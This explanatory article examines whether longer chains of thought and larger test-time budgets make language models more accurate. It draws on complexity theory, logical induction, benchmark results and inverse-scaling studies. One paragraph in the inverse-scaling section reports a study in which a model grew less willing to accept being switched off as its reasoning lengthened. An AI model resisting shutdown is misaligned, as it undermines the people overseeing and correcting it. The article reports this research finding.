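Models need a chain to solve long lists, but they can still fail with one. With a chain, Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, solved 62% of problems that described four rotations in words and 29% of those that described eight. With filler in place of the chain, no Qwen3 model in the test solved more than 3%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Some of this loss may occur because being forced to answer after a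 page of filler is unlike the models' training.

### What a chain of a given length can compute

Let n be the length of the question in tokens, and t(n) the number of tokens the model writes before answering. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME*(t(n)² + n²).

Here TIME(s) is the class of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about s steps. The star allows extra logarithmic factors. CoT(t(n)) is the class that some transformer can solve with t(n) tokens of reasoning. The left half means that t tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a computer. The right half limits what t tokens can do, because a computer can imitate them in roughly t² steps, plus n² for reading the question. The t² term arises because each token may depend on all earlier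 ones.

The consequences depend on how the chain grows with the question:

- Without a chain, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a polynomial number of gates, including gates that take a majority vote.
- A chain of about log n tokens extends this at most to L, the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n. Such a chain cannot decide in general whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets, unless L equals a larger class called NL.
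- A chain of about n tokens can imitate any machine with a fixed number of internal states, including one that keeps track of rotations. No transformer can do this for every such machine without a chain, unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, the class for circuits whose depth grows like log n.
- Chains of polynomial length solve exactly the problems in P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

The constructions behind the left half need an idealised transformer. Its attention spreads evenly over the tokens it selects, each token attends only to earlier ones, and a normalisation step differs slightly from the usual one. The precision of its numbers also grows with the logarithm of the text's length. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes the precision, as real hardware does. A transformer without a chain then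 falls within AC⁰, a smaller class that lacks majority gates. With T tokens of reasoning, it can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Composing rearrangements of five objects, which is closely related to the rotation task, is provably outside AC⁰, so the advantage of a chain in this setting does not depend on an unproved conjecture.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) showed that sufficiently longer chains of thought always allow more problems to be solved. For any reasonable length r(n) of at least n, and any ε > 0, chains of length r(n)^(1+ε) solve strictly more problems than chains of length r(n). For example, some problems can be solved with n^1.01 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. The proof uses the time hierarchy theorem, an established result that computers can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time.

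These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. He and colleagues give an example with a simpler set of 60 operations. A fixed-depth circuit can get every answer right, but their models without a chain of thought got only a quarter right on lists of 128 operations.

AI systems settled so many questions in theoretical computer science in late 2026 that results conditional on old conjectures need checking. The ones above still stand:

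- In August, the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) still placed essentially all known results for transformers without a chain inside TC⁰.
- In October, OpenAI released a proof that random choices add nothing to a computer with logarithmic memory, one of several results that Fortnow (2026) lists in *Open No More*. It does not settle whether L equals NL.
- The same month, as Moon reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (2026), OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem takes exponential time. Merrill and Sabharwal's conditions do not include it.
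- In November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture that P and NP differ. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

P versus NP was still open on 3 December, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) discussed finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is easy, but if P and NP differ, no chain of polynomial length can solve every problem of this kind.

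Merrill and Sabharwal note that chains of about n tokens cannot handle every context-free language, a class that includes nested brackets, unless some method can parse them all in roughly n² steps. The best method they cite takes about n^ω steps, where ω is the exponent for multiplying matrices. OpenAI has since proved that ω is exactly 9/4, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, so that method takes about n^2.25 steps. Faster matrix multiplication cannot reduce this to n², but a different parsing method still might.

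### Four candidates for "day n"

The theorems about logical induction assume a reasoner that assigns a probability to every sentence and retains what it learns, a prover that lists only what follows from the axioms, and infinitely many days. They also assume that no polynomial-time trader can exploit the reasoner by betting at prices equal to its probabilities.

No trained model with a fixed thinking budget meets the last condition. On the nth digit of pi, it would lose to the same trader as the student who always said 50 cents. The trader can use more time as n grows, but the model has a fixed network and a limit on how much text it can read and write, so beyond some n it can't compute the digits that the trader can. A model could meet the condition only if the computation behind each answer could keep growing.

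Matching the tokens within one chain of thought to a logical inductor's days best fits the idea of thinking without new information. Each step of the text can use the earlier ones, and an experimenter can ask the model for its belief at any point. But a chain addresses one question, while most of the useful theorems concern a reasoner that gets a new question every day and has learned from the earlier ones. For one fixed sentence, the theory guarantees only that the probability eventually converges, so even a perfect logical inductor could be further from the truth on day 1,000 than on day 10.

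A chain also has no prover. If a model writes "6 × 7 = 48", that line becomes input for everything after it. The model may correct the error later, but nothing outside the chain will. An inductor's prover would list the right product, and a trader that had bet on 48 would lose influence. A verifier that scores each step can only partly replace the prover. He et al. point out that a single-pass verifier can check a step that follows easily from a few earlier ones, but not one that skips over a long serial computation. The system usually discards the chain when it ends, along with any lesson it contained.

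When a model attempts the same question many times in parallel and the answers are pooled by vote, day n corresponds to the nth attempt. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the vote converges to the probability that the model gives that answer on a single attempt, so the answer with the most votes may be wrong. Suppose the right answer is "even", and each attempt independently has a 40% chance of giving "even" and a 60% chance of giving "odd". A majority vote is then right about 25% of the time with 11 attempts and only about 2% of the time with 101.

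When a language model attempts a question several times and takes a vote, each attempt resembles one of the inductor's traders more than one of its days. The inductor's price is a weighted average of its traders' valuations, much as a vote share is an average over attempts. But the inductor's weights depend on each trader's record, while a simple vote counts every attempt equally and carries nothing over to the next question. Parallel attempts also don't add serial depth, so ten chains of 1,000 tokens cannot replace one chain of 10,000 if each step of the problem depends on the one before.

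Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, most closely matches the way a logical inductor learns from bad bets. After each prediction, training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token more probable. The model uses the same weights for all other text, so what it learns from an error on one passage persists and carries over to new questions.

Language models, however, train on human writing, which brings new information about the world and contains mistakes. Over the decades, Aaronson often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that ω was 2. A model trained on such opinions would learn to repeat them, whereas an inductor's prover, working from consistent axioms, never lists a false theorem. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is closer to the theory because the feedback concerns logical facts. But if the reward depends only on the final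 answer, a lucky guess made with 51% confidence gets the same reward as a correct answer held with justified certainty. Training also normally ends before a user asks a question, so it can't show what happens when the model thinks about that question for longer.

An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools and saving files. Suppose an agent writes proofs in Lean over a long run, keeps those that pass the proof checker, and rereads its notes at the start of each session. Its file of checked proofs corresponds to the prover's list, since it grows over time and contains no false theorems. If the checker is the agent's only tool, the run also adds no new information about the outside world. Unlike the logical induction algorithm, the agent can choose to work on what is relevant to its question.

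This match also has weaknesses. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, warns that someone may mistranslate a theorem into Lean, so that the checker verifies a different statement. An inductor avoids this problem because its sentences are formal from the start. The agent's notes may also mix checked results with unchecked ones. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) reports that many results in OpenAI's October release had no Lean version, and that the company warned that some of these could have problems. Because the agent's weights stay fixed, a failed prediction affects later ones only if the agent writes it down, finds it again and takes it into account.

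| What counts as a day | Does the belief change through thinking alone? | Does an outside check correct errors? | Do lessons carry over to other questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token in one chain | Yes | No | No, if the system discards the chain |
| A sample in a vote | Yes, but the vote only averages | No | No |
| A training step | No, the text brings new information | Yes, though the text can be wrong | Yes |
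| A session of an agent with notes and a proof checker | Yes, if it has no other outside source | Yes, for formal statements | Yes, through the notes |

Tokens and samples are the easiest to experiment with, because a researcher can hold the model and the question fixed and vary only the amount of computation. But they lack outside correction and memory across questions, the two features that make an inductor improve. A failure of the model's beliefs to improve over a longer chain therefore doesn't count against logical induction, and the theorems don't explain any improvement that does occur. Agent runs satisfy more of the premises, but a run that ends in a list of proofs provides no probabilities to check. Fortnow notes that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it received, but testing its calibration would require the probability of success it had assigned to each problem beforehand.

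### One price, three readings of a belief

A logical inductor's belief in a sentence is the price it assigns to that sentence. A language model doesn't output such prices, so an experimenter has to extract a number, usually in one of three ways. Suppose the question is again whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even. The figures here are invented.

- Token probability: directly after the question, the model gives "even" a 52% chance of being its next token.
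- Answer frequency: of 100 separate chains, 70 end with "even".
- Stated confidence: asked how likely the digit is to be even, the model writes "90%".

All three can describe the same model correctly, because they measure different things. The 52% comes from one pass through the network, so on a task that needs serial work it may be close to a guess however well the model could reason. The 70% averages over everything the model might write first:

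P(answer is "even") = sum over all chains c of P(c) × P("even" | c).

Once a chain is complete, its final token probability is usually close to 0 or 1, because the chain already contains the answer. In one experiment, He and colleagues cut off Qwen3-32B's chains on a set of 2024 competition problems and forced an answer. When they kept 25%, 50% and 75% of each chain, the model was right 13%, 33% and 60% of the time, and the kept text already stated the answer on 16%, 38% and 68% of the problems. A token probability late in a chain may therefore show mainly that the model can read its own text. Garrabrant and colleagues say a good reasoner should avoid extreme probabilities for statements that lack a proof. A probability that jumps to 99% because the previous line reads "so the digit is even" does not meet that standard.

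Answer frequency has a different defect, which is that it can differ from the reasoner's degree of belief. A reasoner that is 70% sure the digit is even, and always gives its best guess, will answer "even" 100% of the time. The frequency also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. At temperature zero the model always picks the most probable token, so in principle every chain comes out the same and the frequency of an answer can only be 0% or 100%.

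Stated confidence is the closest to a price, since one can ask for it about any sentence, including a negation or a claim about the model's own later answers. Yet it is also text that the model generates, and it may depend on the wording of the request or on how people in the training data talk about confidence. It need not agree with what the model does. A logical inductor, by contrast, learns to have accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities. In a language model, that agreement is something to measure and not to assume. (Researchers also train probes, small classifiers that estimate a belief from the network's internal activity.)

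The result of an experiment can depend on which of these readings it uses. If an experimenter compares the 52% before the chain with the stated 90% after it, belief appears to have risen by 38 points, even if the model would have stated 90% at the start. If one of the inductor's traders could deal at both numbers, it would buy a share in "even" at 52 cents and sell it at 90, gaining 38 cents whatever the digit turned out to be.

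## Experiments in which more thinking raises accuracy

Experimenters can directly test whether more thinking improves a language model's answers by running the same model on the same questions with a small thinking budget and then a larger one, and comparing its accuracy. If only the budget differs, any difference in accuracy beyond chance is an effect of the budget. Such experiments have found large gains, especially in mathematics and on logic puzzles, though each further increase in the budget usually adds less.

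### Why the experimenter has to set the budget

When nothing controls how much they write, reasoning models tend to write more on harder questions. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and a model writes 1,000 tokens on each easy one and 10,000 on each hard one. The accuracies below are invented.

| Questions | Accuracy with 1,000 tokens | Accuracy with 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
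| Easy | 90% | 95% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% |
| All | 55% | 67.5% |

The larger budget helps this model on both easy and hard questions, even though 90% of its short chains are right and only 40% of its long ones are. Harder questions produce both longer chains and more errors, so this gap doesn't show that long reasoning does harm.

Comparing chains on the same question doesn't fully solve this problem. A model that makes an early mistake may use thousands of tokens trying to correct it, so the long chains will include more attempts that had already gone wrong.

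Experimenters can set the budget by cutting the chain off, forcing it to continue, or choosing one of the developer's effort settings. A cut-off may exaggerate the benefit of a long chain, because the model has to answer before finishing its reasoning, which its training may not have prepared it for. An effort setting such as "low" or "max" avoids this, but the model still determines how many tokens it writes on each question. A sound comparison of two settings therefore uses all the answers at each.

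### The first budget experiments

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024), Snell and colleagues varied how much computation a version of Google's PaLM 2 model used on competition mathematics questions. The computation went either to revising answers or to searching with a verifier that scored each step. The researchers sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easy questions, while harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Choosing the method to suit the difficulty matched the performance of ordinary best-of-N sampling with about a quarter of the computation. No method helped much on the hardest questions.

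In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked examples of reasoning, then forced it to keep thinking. Whenever the model produced the marker that ends its thinking, their program replaced it with the word "Wait". The word gave the model no information about the problem, and because the program added it whether or not the model was right, it did not signal an error either. On the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 questions, accuracy rose from 50% to 57%. That is only two more questions, so the result illustrates the method but is a poor measure of the effect's size. The gains levelled off after about six forced continuations, and too many could send the model into a loop.

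*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports an early test of parallel attempts by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's o3 model with 6 samples per puzzle and again with 1,024. The larger run used 172 times as much computation and raised the score from 75.7% to 87.5%, an average gain of about 1.6 percentage points for each doubling of computation.

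### Score against effort in 2026

The company Artificial Analysis tests models on coding, science, office work and general knowledge, and combines the results into the Intelligence Index. The company's *GPT-6 Astra* gives results at five effort settings for an OpenAI model released in September 2026.

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens, all tests | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 |
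| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 |

Going from low to medium added 9 points and used 7.9 million more tokens. Going from medium to max added only 5 points and used another 36.1 million, so each extra token added about an eighth as much. The gain per doubling of tokens also shrank. Going from low to medium took slightly less than one doubling and added 9 points, while going from high to max took slightly more than one and added 2.

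Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 shows a similar pattern at the top of its range. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that its score rose from 58 at low effort to 66 at max, while its output grew elevenfold, from 13.1 million tokens to 143.7 million. Raising the score from 65 to 66 increased the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. Older Claude models wrote about 4% of the output, because the test sent them the requests that Anthropic's safety system had flagged. The scores are not comparable with those in the table. On 9 September, eight days after that report, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave both models 53 at max effort on a revised index.

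Newer models score higher, but comparing models does not isolate the effect of more thinking. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports a score of 65 with 275 million output tokens. GPT-6 Astra at max effort scored 57 with about a fifth as many tokens. The two models also differ in training and perhaps in size, so we can't tell how many of the 8 points came from the extra output. Scores can also rise while output falls. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, and that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5 points higher than its predecessor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that both new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Better training can evidently replace some of the thinking a model does when it answers.

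The index also includes tasks in which the model uses tools and receives new information. Static puzzles are a cleaner test of deliberation because the question contains everything the model will see. In ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), raising the effort from high to max lifted the score on the harder set of grid puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, from 88.3% to 90.4%. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, the score was 97.5% at both settings. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes levelling off as the typical result of longer thinking. Part of the reason may be that the best models already solve nearly all the questions. In ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 98.5% and 93.8%. Scores can also fall with more effort. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* reports lower scores at max effort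 on two coding benchmarks.

### When more effort means less computation

The newest ARC test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by making moves and watching what happens. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares six effort settings under two setups. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the system condenses long histories. Each entry gives the score and the cost of the whole run.

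| Effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With notes only, the score rose by 45 percentage points between low and max effort, while the cost fell by about a third. The model probably wastes fewer moves when it thinks harder before each one, so it reaches the end of a game with less total computation. The effort setting controls how readily the model thinks at each step, which can be a poor guide to its total computation on a long task. A plot of score against money spent would make it seem that more computation lowered the score.

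Another oddity is that turning reasoning off beat low effort by almost 18 points. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* reports a milder case, in which the model scored 45 and wrote 12 million output tokens with reasoning off. If that score comes from the same version of the index as the 43 at low effort, the model did slightly better with reasoning off, but it also wrote more. A model can work through a problem in its visible answer when it has no separate space for reasoning, so "none" does not necessarily mean less thinking than "low".

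Keeping the earlier reasoning made more difference than any change in effort. At low effort, keeping it raised the score from 17.5% to 98.0% and nearly halved the cost. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports a similar effect for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored roughly three times as much with a sixth of the output tokens. A model that discards its reasoning after each move has to work out the same things again. A logical inductor doesn't have this problem because everything the prover has listed stays on the list. But ARC-AGI-3 cannot show that thinking alone improves beliefs, because each move also reveals something new about the game.

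### Many attempts at one question

The gains from parallel attempts follow from simple probability. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a particular question is right. An attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one is right, called coverage or pass@k, is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts, since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. It would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance.

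The value of p differs from question to question, which an average doesn't show. Suppose the model has a 10% chance on half the questions in a test and no chance on the rest. Its average accuracy is still 5%, but 20 attempts per question give a coverage of only 44%, and more attempts can't raise it above 50%. A coverage curve that levels off early may mean that the model can't answer some of the questions.

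Coverage assumes that somebody can recognise the right answer. Researchers who report it usually mark the attempts with an answer key, which an ordinary user does not have. A majority vote needs no key. With two possible answers and three attempts, the vote is right if all three attempts are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If each attempt is right with probability p = 60%, a majority vote of three attempts is right 65% of the time. For any odd number of attempts k, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(k, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ over every i greater than k/2, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i attempts are right. As k grows, this chance approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below it. It would therefore approach 0 for the digit of pi that a model got right on only 40% of its attempts.

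When a question has many possible answers, the right one can win with much less than half of the votes, because it only needs to be the most common. Consider two questions that a model gets right on 30% of its attempts. On the first, seven wrong answers come up 10% of the time each. On the second, one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, and three others share the remaining 30%. With 100 attempts, the right answer wins the vote more than 99% of the time on the first question but only about 10% of the time on the second. With 1,000 attempts, it almost never wins on the second. Coverage after 100 attempts is practically 100% on both questions.

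The vote therefore removes random error but not systematic error. It can raise accuracy over a whole test because the most common answer is right on many questions, but it can also make the model more reliably wrong on the others.

### What a checker adds

With a perfect checker, the system can generate attempts until one passes and return that one, so its accuracy equals its coverage. On the second question above, where voting fails, 10 attempts would produce a right answer 97% of the time.

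Real checkers make mistakes, and these matter most when right answers are rare. Suppose the checker accepts a right answer with probability a and a wrong one with probability f, and the system returns the first answer that the checker accepts. The chance that this answer is right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

If a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, then on the problem that the model solves 5% of the time, an accepted answer is right only 32% of the time, because the model produces 19 wrong answers for every right one. If the checker accepted only 1% of wrong answers, this would rise to 83%. These percentages don't depend on the number of attempts, so more sampling cannot make up for a checker that passes wrong answers. If the system instead searches for the answer with the highest score, a larger search also has more chances to find a wrong answer that the checker scores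 too highly.

A proof checker such as Lean almost eliminates false acceptances, provided that the formal statement means what its author intended. This makes very long searches worthwhile even when nearly every attempt fails. Running the checker is itself computation, since whether a proof follows the rules is a logical fact, whereas an answer key supplies information that the model is supposed to work out.

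### Which kinds of question gain

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied where a chain of thought raises accuracy. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared prompting for a chain of thought with prompting for a direct answer. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons.

| Kind of task | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
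| Symbolic and algorithmic | 14.2 |
| Mathematics | 12.3 |
| Logical reasoning | 6.9 |
| All other kinds together | 0.7 |

On all other kinds of task, average performance was 56.1% without a chain of thought and 56.8% with one. Both averages are well below 100%, so a ceiling on the scores cannot explain the small gain.

The researchers also tested 14 models on 20 datasets. The gain reached 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but there was little or no difference on questions about common sense. MMLU, a broad exam in dozens of school and university subjects, contains both kinds of question. Up to 95% of its total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's output. Whether an equals sign appears can depend on the model, as the length of the chain does, so the sign marks the questions that the model treated as mathematics.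 These may not be quite the same as the questions that needed mathematics.

These are mostly tasks on which the model's uncertainty is logical. Sprague and colleagues call a problem symbolic if it fits naturally into an agreed formal system, as 12 × 4 fits into arithmetic. Once someone has written such a problem in formal terms, its answer follows and only has to be computed. Their example of a problem that is not symbolic asks where on a river one could catch water in a cup held upright on a sunny day. The answer, "at a waterfall", depends on knowing about rivers and cannot be derived from any agreed system of rules. A model that lacks the relevant fact cannot get it by thinking more.

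Another experiment fits this reading. It separated planning a solution, such as turning a story into equations, from executing it. Chain of thought helped mainly with execution, where everything follows from what is already written. Passing the model's plan to a conventional solver worked even better, presumably because the solver doesn't make arithmetic mistakes.

The match is not exact. Questions in the MuSiQue dataset require combining several facts, such as finding the birthplace of a film's director. Much of that work is inference, yet chain of thought brought no overall improvement. One possible reason, from the theory of transformers, is that the inference is short enough for a single pass through the network, so the extra depth of a chain is not needed. A large gain may therefore require both logical uncertainty and a question that takes more steps than one pass can perform. There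 were also exceptions in the other direction, including a dataset on judging dialogue, where chain of thought helped considerably on questions with no obvious mathematics or logic.

Sprague and colleagues note that a fair comparison of the two prompts would give both the same amount of computation, for example by combining several direct answers. That objection matters to someone choosing a method, but a test of whether more computation helps has to vary the amount of computation. A more serious limitation is that the models are older. They wrote chains of thought mostly because they were prompted to, and had not gone through the reinforcement learning that produces today's reasoning models. Such training might extend the gains to other kinds of task.

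### A 60-hour search

A single long run in 2026 shows how much computation can achieve on a question whose answer was already fixed. HAWK was a candidate for a new American standard for digital signatures, which let a computer verify who sent a message. It was designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000.

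HAWK's security relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Mathematicians had proved that an attack would be possible if one could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, but nobody knew whether this could be done for HAWK's lattice. The answer already followed from the published specification, so the uncertainty was strictly logical.

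Several copies of the model worked in parallel, with mathematical software, access to published papers and the ability to message one another. The researcher, who was not an expert on lattices, mostly gave advice on managing the project. Two copies investigated the crucial idea. One rejected it too early as infeasible, but the other found a way to make it work, and after exchanging messages they agreed that the attack was effective. If the two initial verdicts had been put to a majority vote instead, the idea would have had at best an even chance of being accepted.

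The copies could then run the attack, which was a strong check. The code runs in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK that its designers had published as a challenge. For the smallest version of HAWK, experts had expected an attack to take about 2⁶⁴ steps, and the new one takes about 2³⁸, which is 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remain impractical to break, though their keys would have to double in size to regain the intended security. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside commentary, points out that the attack extends well-known tools and uses no fundamentally new mathematics.

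The same model found an improved attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, but nobody could run the attack because it requires an impossible amount of data. The model found the method in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. The search also involved a kind of forced continuation, since Claude at first maintained that there was nothing to find and Anthropic's researcher had to send several messages urging it to keep looking for something new.

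These runs are illustrations, not experiments. Anthropic published them because they succeeded, and no matching run was stopped after 6 hours, so the effect of the other 54 hours is unknown. The model also had outside help from the papers and the researcher's advice, although the most important results in the papers were theorems, which it could in principle have derived itself.

### Accuracy and belief

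When accuracy rises with an assigned budget and no new information arrives, the extra computation must have made more of the model's final answers correct. We would expect this of a reasoner whose beliefs improve with thinking, but it is weaker evidence than a falling Brier score, the first of the five properties that logical induction suggests.

A model can get more answers right while its probabilities become less accurate overall, as measured by the Brier score. Suppose that with a short chain a model gets 60% of its answers right and gives each a confidence of 60%, for a Brier score of 0.24. With a long chain it gets 70% right but gives every answer a confidence of 99%. Its Brier score rises to 0.29 because each wrong answer now receives almost the maximum penalty.

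Average accuracy can also rise while accuracy on some questions falls, since a longer chain of thought, like a revision, may make some right answers wrong while correcting a larger number of wrong ones. To count both kinds of change, a researcher has to test the same questions at every thinking budget, several times each to average out chance.

More thinking can also improve a belief without changing the answer. Suppose a model assigns a true claim a probability of 55% after a short chain of thought and 95% after a long one. It is right both times, so its accuracy is unchanged, but its squared error falls from about 0.20 to 0.0025.

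## Experiments in which more thinking does not help or does harm

On some tasks a language model is no more accurate after writing ten times as many reasoning tokens, and on a few it is less accurate. The model may lack a fact that thinking cannot supply, or it may be able to answer correctly but reason its way to a wrong answer. Only the second kind of failure counts against the comparison with logical induction, because logical induction is not meant to supply missing facts.

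### Simple questions with distracting details

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy, a pattern known as inverse scaling. They tested nine models in two setups. In the first, they assigned a reasoning budget, such as 1,024 or 4,096 tokens, or chose an effort setting. In the second, they set no budget, drew five answers to each question, and compared the shorter reasoning chains with the longer ones. The second setup gives weaker evidence that longer reasoning does harm, because an early mistake can itself make a chain long.

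In the simplest task, the model is told that it has, for example, an apple and an orange, given irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and asked how many fruits it has. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning. As its reasoning budget grew, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the mathematical distractors and to about 80% with the code. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 did not change much with the mathematical distractors and improved with the code. DeepSeek R1's accuracy changed little under assigned budgets, but when it chose its own reasoning length and faced five mathematical distractors, its accuracy dropped from 70% on the shortest chains of reasoning to 30% on the longest. In their written reasoning, the models often reached the simple answer and then returned to the distractors, as if they had to use every number in the prompt.

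Familiar wording caused a related error. In one question, models read about a room of people in which two probably share a birthday, and had to say how many rooms there were. They treated this as the birthday paradox, a well-known probability puzzle, and applied its solution instead of answering "one". o3 did better when added distractors made the puzzle harder to recognise.

In another task, models predict a student's grade from habits such as sleep and hours of study. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. With longer reasoning, Opus 4 relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Other models gave mixed results, and Qwen3-32B improved. Showing the models 8 or 16 real students with their grades largely removed the problem. Models cannot establish how habits relate to grades by thinking alone, because that is an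 empirical question, but longer thinking also made Opus 4's initially sensible guesses worse.

Zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who stands where, involve purely logical uncertainty. When the reasoning budget was assigned, R1's accuracy fell with more reasoning, o3's mostly varied within the margin of error, and Opus 4's rose, fell and recovered. When the models chose the length themselves, all three did worse on longer chains, in which they tested one hypothesis after another and questioned sound deductions. The declines were clearest in this second setup, but it makes it harder to tell whether longer reasoning caused the errors.

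Gema and colleagues also asked models whether they would accept being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4's acceptance rate fell from 60% to 47% with more reasoning, but such questions have no correct answer, so they cannot show whether beliefs became more accurate. On ordinary arithmetic tests, the models stayed highly accurate at every reasoning length. The researchers designed the new tasks to produce inverse scaling, so the results show that it can happen but not how common it is.

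### Games with hidden rules

Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave eight models short records of play from chess, poker, dice games and blackjack, and asked them to infer the rules. (NeurIPS published the study that year as *Evaluating the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*.) Some rules were ordinary and others were invented, such as one for a chess piece that moves in a straight line and then one square diagonally. GPT-4o judged whether each proposed rule matched the real one.

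Most models scored over 90% on the ordinary rules. On one invented chess rule, models without reasoning training, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, scored 55% to 65%, while the reasoning models scored below 25%. This experiment compares different models rather than one model at several reasoning budgets, so size or training may explain part of the gap. The version of DeepSeek-R1 tested, for example, had only 32 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues also ran a test closer to a budget experiment. They capped the reasoning models at 1,000 tokens, which improved accuracy moderately in all four games.

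They explain the failures with a simple model of a chain of thought. Let e be the gap between the model's current belief and the truth. At each step the model poses a sub-question, answers it, and moves its belief:

new e = (1 − γα)e + γ × noise.

Here γ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the belief moves, and α, between −1 and 1, measures how well the sub-question bears on the problem. A chain can go wrong because the sub-questions are irrelevant or misleading (α near or below zero), because their answers are wrong (noise), or because the model stops too early or too late.

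Two annotators sorted the failed chains of three reasoning models by these causes. Wrong answers to sub-questions made up 79% to 95% of the failures, depending on the game and the model. Most often, the model did arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as card suits. Poor sub-questions caused 3% to 14%, and bad stopping points 1% to 8%.

Jin and colleagues conclude that error falls as reasoning gets longer, up to some best length, and then rises. The equation alone doesn't imply this, because if γ, α and the amount of noise stay the same, the expected squared error moves steadily towards a fixed level. It can fall first and rise later only if the later steps are worse than the earlier ones. With γ = 0.5, α = 1 and noise of variance 1, the fixed level is 1/3. A model that starts with a squared error of 4 improves to 1.25 and then 0.56, while one that starts at 0.1 worsens to 0.28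 and then 0.32. Noisy reasoning therefore harms a belief whose error is already below that level, which fits Opus 4's near-perfect start on the counting questions.

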